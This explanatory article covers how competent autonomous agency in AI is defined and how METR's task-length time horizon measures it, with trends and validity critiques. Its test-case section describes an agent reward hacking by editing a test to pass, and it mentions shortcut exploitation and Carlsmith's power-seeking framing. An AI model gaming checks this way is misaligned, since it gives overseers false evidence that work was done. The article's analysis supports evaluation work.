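# Competent autonomous agency in AI systems: how it is defined and measured, and why forecasters disagree about which skills matter most

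## What "competent autonomous agency" means

Competent autonomous agency is the ability of an AI system to pursue a goal through a long series of actions, with little human help, and to succeed at work that skilled people find hard. A system can have these three properties in very different amounts. Agents built on language models now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and forecasters disagree about what this implies. Some expect the same kind of system to handle most office and research work soon. Others think the skill is limited to a particular type of task. They disagree partly about facts and partly because people use "agent" and "autonomous" to mean several different things.

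AI researchers have used the word "agent" loosely from the start. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces its use in the field to a 1973 paper on the actor model, a scheme for organizing computation in which an agent played its part on cue from a script. Many researchers today would cite a script as an example of something that is not an agent.

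### Models, scaffolds and agents

A model here is a large neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. On its own, it can't act on the world. For example, it can write a command to delete a file but can't run it. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. A model running in such a loop is an agent. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write this system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the scaffold (which they call a harness), E is the environment in which actions take effect, and U is the person or institution that assigns the task.

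Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug. The scaffold sends the model the request and a description of the tools it may use. The model replies with a command, perhaps to search the program's files for a function that appears in the error message. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input. The model then issues commands to open a file, edit a line and run the program's tests. If a test fails, the failure message becomes the next observation, and the model produces another edit. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time, cost or number of steps.

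A test score reflects both the model and the software around it, not just the model. Zhu and Cai give the example of SWE-agent, a software-repair system with commands and feedback designed for a language model. Changing that interface changed the results even when the model stayed the same.

Training on verifiable tasks explains much of why agents improved at code and mathematics first. A verifiable task is one whose success somebody, or more often a program, can check quickly and objectively. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Without a dependable grader there is little to learn from. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make a task suitable:

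- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the check tracks real quality closely;
- the grader can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

A programming problem with thorough tests has most of these properties, as does a competition math problem with an answer key. A new diet has almost none of them. Anyone can propose one in a sentence, but it takes years to find out whether it helps people.

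Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But Wei also notes that benchmarks that are hard to check seldom become popular, so the record includes few cases that could count against the law. The way training works is a better argument for it. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes tasks that merely take a lot of resources to check from other hard-to-verify tasks, and predicts that AI will automate the former much sooner. Much ordinary work is messy in a wider sense, with unclear goals, missing context, other people involved or no automatic check.

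### Taking the phrase apart

A system's competence is how hard a task it can complete and how reliably it can do so. Its autonomy is how little human direction, correction and checking it needs while it works. Agency is choosing actions to reach a goal and adjusting them when circumstances change.

Competence, autonomy and agency can each vary while the other two stay fixed. A chess engine with less time to search plays worse, but it pursues checkmate in the same way and needs no more help, so only its competence has changed. Two coding agents that repair the same bugs equally well and at the same rate differ in autonomy if one needs an engineer to supply log files and confirm each diagnosis. A script and an agent that both compile a sales report every night differ in agency. Both do the job equally well without supervision while the input files keep their names and formats, but when someone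 renames a folder, the script stops with an error and the agent searches for the folder.

The three properties differ in meaning, but in practice they tend to rise together. In the last example, once the set of tasks includes renamed folders, agency raises competence, because a system that cannot adjust will fail more of the tasks. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from OpenAI, draws a similar conceptual distinction between how agentic a system is and how well it performs, but adds that better performance may allow a system to act as an agent in new settings.

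### Permission, running time and goals

*Separating Capability from Permission*, a 2026 paper from ExxonMobil by Zheng, Dong and colleagues, distinguishes what an AI system can do from what it is allowed to do, much as an employee may be able to do a job but still need a manager's approval to start it. The paper's Autonomous Capability Level describes what the system could do if nobody restrained it. Its Allowed Autonomy Level describes what an organization authorizes, from A1, where a person calls the agent for one bounded task, to A5, where people set policies and the agent makes decisions within them. Capability is the upper limit on permission, and risk, reversibility and accountability determine how far below that limit the organization stays. An agent that sends commands to a chemical process may deserve less freedom than an equally capable coding agent that commits its changes to version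 control, because the chemical process commands are harder to reverse.

Much of the literature on measuring autonomy is about what agents are permitted to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision and define five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They show how a developer could build an example agent, asked for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI, at every level without changing the model's capability. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, likewise ties autonomy to how people configure a system rather than to which tools it has. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the scaffold's code without running the agent. This takes fewer resources and is safer than a live test, but the score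 can measure only how much freedom the scaffold gives the model, not whether the model would use it well.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, observe that the field has no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy. They add that more autonomy always means less outside direction or oversight. This is true of the autonomy a system is permitted but not of its ability, since a system may be able to work alone even while people watch it.

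The freedom people grant an AI agent and what it can handle can also change at different speeds. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had switched from approving each step to watching for problems. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that people grant the models less freedom than they can handle. However, the data come from one company's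 product in one period, and the conclusion depends partly on comparing two quantities that are easy to confuse.

Those quantities are how long an agent runs and how hard its task is, both measured in minutes and hours. In the same study, the median Claude Code turn, from when it started work to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic sets this beside an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with 50% success, but cautions that the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR's figure, called a time horizon, measures difficulty in human working time, and the model may run for far less. A faster model would have shorter turns even as its time horizon grew.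 A report that an agent worked alone all night is thus weak evidence of competence unless it also gives the time a skilled person would need for the same result.

A system's goals are also separate from its skill at reaching them. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) distinguishes the objectives for which designers or evolution selected a system from the goals the system itself has. Insects sustain complicated societies without understanding what their behavior achieves. Ngo puts image classifiers in the same group, and probably the game-playing systems AlphaStar and OpenAI Five as well. Conversely, a beginner at chess can have the goal of winning but lose for lack of skill.

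Ngo argued that agency is a set of abilities that training must select for, and that a model without agency might still learn to answer questions no human can. Ngo also gave the counterargument that environments rewarding long-run strategy would select for agency, and that economic pressure would favor more agentic products. Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks looks closer to such environments, since an attempt earns its reward only if a whole sequence of actions works. It is still unclear whether this training produces goals that outlast the assigned task.

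### The main published definitions

Writers have defined agency for different purposes, and a measurement built on one definition would often miss what another is about.

Shavit and colleagues wanted a vocabulary for deciding who is responsible when an agent causes harm. They define "agenticness" as the extent to which a system can adapt to reach difficult goals in complex environments with little supervision, and they divide it into four components. Goal complexity covers how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. Environmental complexity covers how many domains, parties and tools are involved, and over how long a period. Adaptability is how well the system responds to unexpected circumstances, and independent execution is how reliably it succeeds with little intervention. Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from consciousness and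 from a system's setting its own goals. They also distinguish it from performance, but their components do not fully support that distinction, because measuring how hard a goal is for people and how reliably the system reaches it amounts to measuring competence.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that increase agency, especially in combination:

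- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as though built for a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time.

The paper's example is a literature review. A user with a search engine picks the papers, reads them and writes the summary, while a more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest. Success matters much less in this definition, since a system could score highly on all four characteristics and still write a bad review. That suits the paper's focus on harm, because an incompetent system that affects the world directly can do a lot of harm.

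*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets a much higher bar because it is about systems that could take power from humanity. It requires three properties together. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking, engineering or political strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the consequences of gaining or keeping power over people. By Carlsmith's account, a thermostat does not plan, and the Go program AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not plan in this sense unless it writes the plan to promote an objective. To count as an agentic planner, a system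 only has to resemble a planner closely enough that treating it as one predicts its behavior, whatever its internal mechanism.

Ngo's list focuses more on a system's internal workings. Its six traits, all matters of degree, are self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing plans by their outcomes), scale (sensitivity to distant and long-term effects), coherence and flexibility. A calculator probably has none of them. A GPS navigator has a little consequentialism, because it reroutes drivers around traffic. Ngo defends this approach by arguing that practically any behavior maximizes some utility function, so behavior alone does not reveal a goal. However, the traits are hard to measure, since no task score shows, for example, whether a system understands itself to be part of the world.

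Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, come closest to the three-part division used here. They rate performance against skilled adults: "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. They rate generality separately, as narrow or general, and autonomy on its own scale, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose which level to use. However, the scheme has no separate rating for agency and does not specify which tasks should count toward generality.

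In 2025, Bent argued that the loose use of "agent" makes research hard to reproduce and may lead lawmakers to rely on obsolete or partial definitions. Bent proposed that an agent must, at minimum, have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps and adapt them, and keep track of the state of its surroundings between interactions. Systems that meet these requirements can still differ along five dimensions, including autonomy. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) still found no accepted definition. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is mostly about autonomy, whereas Anthropic's description emphasizes models that direct their own processes and use of tools. For its study of Claude Code, Anthropic used a simpler definition: any AI system with tools that let it take actions. This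 definition is easy to apply to millions of records, but it includes many systems that Bent would exclude.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, advise against looking for a single correct definition. They instead describe an "agential profile" of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy, which is the capacity to exercise the other six without outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place on a reef and a robot vacuum cleaner both have low profiles, but both have some claim to be agents. Chai and Railton note that people still set the end goals of most current AI agents, so the systems choose only sub-goals and means. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, discusses a related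 but separate problem. Most agents start work only when a request or a schedule triggers them, so the decision whether to act at all is made outside the system. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but the ability it describes, deciding whether to act, is one that a benchmark of assigned tasks cannot measure.

### Five test cases

The differences between the definitions are easier to see on particular systems.

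| Case | Competence | Autonomy | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess engine | Better than any human, at one game | Needs no help during play | Plans toward a win; cannot pursue anything else |
| A script that runs unattended for a month | Only the fixed job its author wrote | Very high while conditions hold | Close to none |
| A model that proves a famous theorem chosen by people | Extremely high on one verifiable task | Depends on how much guidance people gave | Depends on whether it searched and revised or answered once |
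| An agent that delivers a freelance project | Comparable to a paid professional, on that project | High if the client did not have to steer | Substantial |
| An agent that passes a test by editing it | Unproven on the intended task | High | Substantial, in pursuit of the wrong goal |

The definitions differ most over chess engines, which can be highly competent and plan ahead but have almost no ability to do a job. Morris and colleagues rate the engine Stockfish as superhuman but narrow. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, which plays chess and other games, as a planner. Shavit and colleagues mention Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as an early agentic system, but they would rate any chess-only program low for the complexity of its environment. Of the properties Chan and colleagues list, a chess engine has goal-directedness and planning but hardly any direct effect on the world.

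The script is the reverse case. It runs for about 720 hours, far longer than any turn in Anthropic's data, at a task that may take a person minutes. Chan and colleagues similarly judge factory robots to be highly autonomous but without agency. The script would rank at the top of Feng and colleagues' levels because its user only observes, a rating that correctly describes what the script is permitted to do but doesn't indicate its ability.

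An AI system's proof of a famous theorem is harder to judge as evidence of autonomy, which depends on how the system produced the proof rather than on the prestige of the result. People picked the problem, so the proof gives little evidence of research taste, the ability to choose questions worth pursuing. If mathematicians also suggested the approach and discarded a hundred failed attempts, the system needed a lot of help. The proof is real either way, and a proof-checking program can settle its correctness, so the task is among those best suited to training. It would be a mistake to dismiss such a result as narrow, or to infer from it that the same model could run a research group.

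The freelance project requires less brilliance but a wider mix of abilities. The brief is usually incomplete, the files arrive in odd formats, and a client rather than a program judges the work. An agent that delivers acceptable work under those conditions has shown some of all three properties. In Ferreira's terms, this is delegated agency, because the client grants the agent its authority and can revoke it. One delivery proves only that success is possible, a point Zhu and Cai make about demonstrations in general. They add that a single completed run provides little evidence about rare and serious failures.

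An agent that edits the test is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. It found an unexpected route to a measurable objective, with no help, in an environment that its designers thought they understood. By most of the definitions above, that is rather capable agency, but the passing score is no evidence that the agent can write the program. Ngo's distinction applies here because the designers' objective (working software) differs from the goal that the behavior served (a passing test). Lassiter and Bent cite work on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a shared system for running agent benchmarks, whose creators warn that agents often exploit shortcuts and that evaluations seldom detect or penalize this.

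### Four choices in any measurement

Anyone who wants a number for competent autonomous agency has to decide four things, and the definitions above mostly leave them open.

An evaluator has to choose which tasks to use and whose performance sets the standard. Verifiable tasks are easy to score, but they favor the skills that training has already improved. Messy tasks resemble more of the economy, but evaluators have to pay people to judge the results. Records of actual use are skewed too, since software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. For the standard, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Measuring a human baseline, the time such people take on the same task, requires hiring them.

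Another question is how much human help to allow. Help includes hints and corrections, as well as writing a clear brief, setting up the software and throwing away bad outputs. Questions from the agent are harder to classify. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which would look like low autonomy in a simple count of interventions. But Morris and colleagues treat knowing when to ask for help as an ability that general systems need, and most employers would probably agree.

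The evaluator must also decide what counts as success. A program can compare the agent's actions with a reference list, inspect the final state of the files, or run tests, and a person can judge whether the work is fit to use. These methods can give different results. Lassiter and Bent describe a Tool Dexterity Index that gives +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent could score well on it and still leave the job unfinished. Zhu and Cai point out that a tool call can match the reference exactly even though nobody authorized it. The test-editing agent shows why at least part of the check should be something the agent cannot change.

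The last element is reliability. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, on which systems that sometimes completed a task did much worse when they had to complete it on every repeated trial. An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts, independently each time, has about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of succeeding four times in a row. If a program checks each attempt and the agent can try up to four times, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that misreads an instruction once will often misread it again, so actual figures usually fall between these two. Whether consistent success or a single success matters more depends on whether a reliable check exists and how much harm a failed attempt does.

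## Task length as a measure of competence

METR's time horizon measures an agent's competence by how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks the agent can complete with a given reliability. METR settles the choices that the published definitions leave open. It uses mostly software tasks, compares the agent with paid professionals, has the agent work alone, scores the result with a program, and usually reports the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

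*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because ordinary benchmarks show progress over many years poorly. Designers often choose questions because current models fail them, which skews any comparison with people. Models also reach top scores on each new benchmark so quickly that no single benchmark can compare GPT-2, from 2019, with a model from 2025. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea of using human time as the common scale.

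Length is a plausible stand-in for difficulty because a longer task usually has more steps, and an agent can go wrong at any of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's announcement of the paper, observes that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. The logarithm of the time humans took to complete a task accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate, which fits this explanation.

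### Building and timing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning, each eight hours long. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps lasting from one to 30 seconds, so that it could measure models from before 2023 as well. Some examples show the range:

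| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for simulating trades run 30 times faster on a graphics chip | 8 hours |

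By Kwa and colleagues' account, tasks start to resemble small projects that somebody might pay for at around one hour.

METR then pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. For the original paper, they made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR drops the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without usable timings, including 21 HCAST tasks, researchers estimated the human time.

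Next, METR puts each model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold using a small, separate set of tasks, and runs the agent several times on every task in the main set. The original paper used eight runs per task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page tracking the results, reports that it now uses six. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, it sets the success threshold at a human level. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours.

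METR also checks for reward hacking. Software flags suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. An agent that passes by editing the test should therefore get no credit, unless the cheating goes undetected.

### Fitting the curve

The remaining step turns these results into one number. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

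P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and the fit estimates h and b. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how fast the probability falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect on the exponent as going from ten hours to twenty.

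Suppose an agent has h = 10 hours and b = 0.7. To find its 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, which means that the task must be 1.98 halvings shorter than ten hours. That is a factor of 2^1.98, or about 3.9, and the 80% horizon is about 2.5 hours. The same formula gives the rest of the curve:

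| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 2.5 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 67% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 20% |

A slope of 0.7 means that each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success. That slope is close to what METR has found. Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69.

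The difference between the two horizons matters to anyone who wants to use such an agent, because it will sometimes complete a week's work but will also fail at one in five tasks that a person would finish in a morning. For 99% success, the formula gives a horizon of only about six minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could change the result.

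### What a time horizon does not mean

Task length here means how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can run. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one attempt where a person would try several versions.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It then put the model's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repeating the attempt will not help on many tasks.

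METR does not count a collection of separate short tasks as one long task. It would treat a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

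The people METR hires know their field but have never seen the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often be much faster. The horizon applies to tasks like those in the suite, which are mostly software tasks with clear instructions. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks in general.

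### The trend from 2019 to 2025

Kwa and colleagues measured the horizons of 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the current version of the paper, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Horizons grew roughly exponentially with release date, doubling every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

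Kwa and colleagues estimated the interval by repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of task families, tasks and runs. The interval for any single model is wide because two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI system. But the resulting error mostly shifts all models' horizons in the same direction. A suite with unusually easy tasks raises every horizon and has less effect on the growth rate, so Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than any single model's horizon.

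The same reasoning applies to the human times. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would not change. A November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, supports this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

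Exponential growth also limits how much such errors affect forecast dates. Even if all the measured horizons were ten times too long, models following the original trend would make up the difference in a little under two years.

Three other results in the paper bear on how to read the trend:

- The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same pace as the 50% horizon. Reliability improved along with reach, though the gap between the two did not close.
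- o3 was above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain, an early sign that growth had sped up in 2024.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. Models from 2024 gave a figure of 143 days on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's time estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the code, are too low for the easier repairs.

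Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from November 2023, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. This happened in only two of 32 failures by o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length. The o1 agent gave up too early more often, in 16 failures compared with eight for the GPT-4 agent, although its failures were on harder tasks. Much of the gain in measured competence therefore came from better agency, meaning the ability to adjust when something goes wrong.

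### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of the tasks in the original suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a revised version, released in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. It removed or changed tasks mainly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

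The new task suite narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, the estimated horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320, and the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The revision also made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The estimate for the full trend since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the oldest models' earlier scores instead of running them on the new suite.

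The AI models were the same in both calculations. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, which made the line between them steeper. METR attributes the changes to the added tasks, which have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time therefore describes AI progress on a particular set of tasks, and a reasonable change to that set can shift the doubling time by a fifth.

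METR switched its testing software at the same time to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, which allowed a check on how much the scaffold matters. On the original tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes under the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Both changes were well within the confidence intervals, and METR attributes only a small part of the overall revision to the software.

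### Running out of long tasks

METR (2026) reported in its February progress report that most tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and that even the revised suite was nearly saturated, meaning the best models succeeded at almost every task in it.

The horizon is hard to estimate when a suite is saturated, because the 50% point is longer than nearly all the tasks and METR has to extend the curve beyond its data. For example, if an agent succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks and the suite has hardly anything longer, the formula gives a 50% horizon of about 21 hours with a slope b of 1, about 32 hours with a slope of 0.7, and about 55 hours with a slope of 0.5. Shorter tasks give some information about the slope, but they don't show whether it stays the same for much longer tasks.

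Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, advised against taking the number literally, since the suite has few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for those tasks are guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, still took it as evidence that progress was faster than expected. That is reasonable because the errors for different models tend to go in the same direction, so METR can be more confident that Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 than the wide interval suggests.

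Statistical details also began to matter more. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less (METR, 2026). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) goes further by relaxing the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it.

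On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. From then on, the chart could show that a new model had passed that level, but not by how much.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded with harder tasks and published new measurements on November 20, 2026. They appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report on abilities that could speed up AI research itself. Its full title also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the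 original suite. It also added more open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which the models did less well.

Time horizons kept growing at about the recent pace. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks that take a person about a work week. These figures come from press coverage, and "about a work week" is imprecise, but they agree with METR's earlier results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the January suite. Growing from there to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, and the November update came eleven months after METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.5, which implies one doubling every 3.8 months.

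Both articles also state that the original chart showed a doubling about every four months, but the original paper's figure was seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023, and confusing the two estimates hides the acceleration.

Converting doubling times into annual growth shows how much faster the recent estimates are:

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
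|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original suite | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4 times (2.9–4.6) |
| Since 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times (4.8–10.6) |
| Since 2024, January 2026 suite | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

At this speed, a small error in the doubling time greatly changes the forecast. A horizon that doubles every five months grows about 5 times in a year, while one that doubles every two months or so grows about 50 times. Starting from 40 hours, an agent's horizon could reach five weeks of work after a year in the first case and about a year of work in the second.

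Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the original trend and estimated that models would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. One month is about two doublings from 40 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, a year before the early end of that range.

Checking such a result against real people will be expensive. The 2,529 hours of human work behind the original paper would cover about 63 attempts at 40-hour tasks. If half of them failed, as on HCAST and RE-Bench, about 32 usable timings would remain, enough to time ten tasks three times each. The same hours would cover only 15 attempts at month-long tasks. METR therefore has a strong reason to estimate human times for the longest tasks rather than measure them, and errors in those estimates would not cancel out as a uniform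 error does. If METR overestimates the times for long tasks more than for short ones, it will overstate the horizons of the newest models most, and the trend will look steeper than it is.

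## What the task-length measure captures and what it misses

A measure has construct validity if it tracks the thing it is named after. A vocabulary quiz has high construct validity as a test of vocabulary but less as a test of intelligence, even though the two tend to go together. METR's chart plots the length of software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the tasks take humans. People who cite the chart usually want to know how capable agents are and how fast they are improving, but they can learn this from it only to the extent that task length tracks capability.

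Nguyen and Fithian break the problem into five questions, which apply to any scheme that expresses ability in outside units such as human time:

- Do the tasks represent real work?
- Can one difficulty for each task and one ability for each AI system explain the results?
- Does human time mean the same thing on every task, and did the evaluators measure it well?
- Does human time predict how hard a task is for AI?
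- Does doubling the human time add the same amount of difficulty everywhere on the scale?

They address the last two questions with their own statistics, while many other critics have focused on the first three. They find that, across METR's software tasks as a whole, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of how difficult it is for AI.

### Uncertain human times

METR estimated rather than measured the human completion times for most of its longest tasks, and for 29% of all tasks in its January 2026 suite. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated that about 80% of individual timings fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of METR's estimates within a factor of four.

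Errors like these don't fully cancel out, even if they are random. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have been overestimated, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam are more likely to have been lucky. The strongest models' horizons depend on those tasks, so those horizons are probably too long. When Barry treated every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' horizons fell by 10 to 15%. Barry also added random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backward to estimate the horizons with no error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by about 25 to 40%, though that estimate is very uncertain.

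The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon, and can even make it fall when performance improves. When Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%, so the gap between the two horizons is probably narrower than in METR's published figures.

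Most of these changes stay within METR's wide confidence intervals. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

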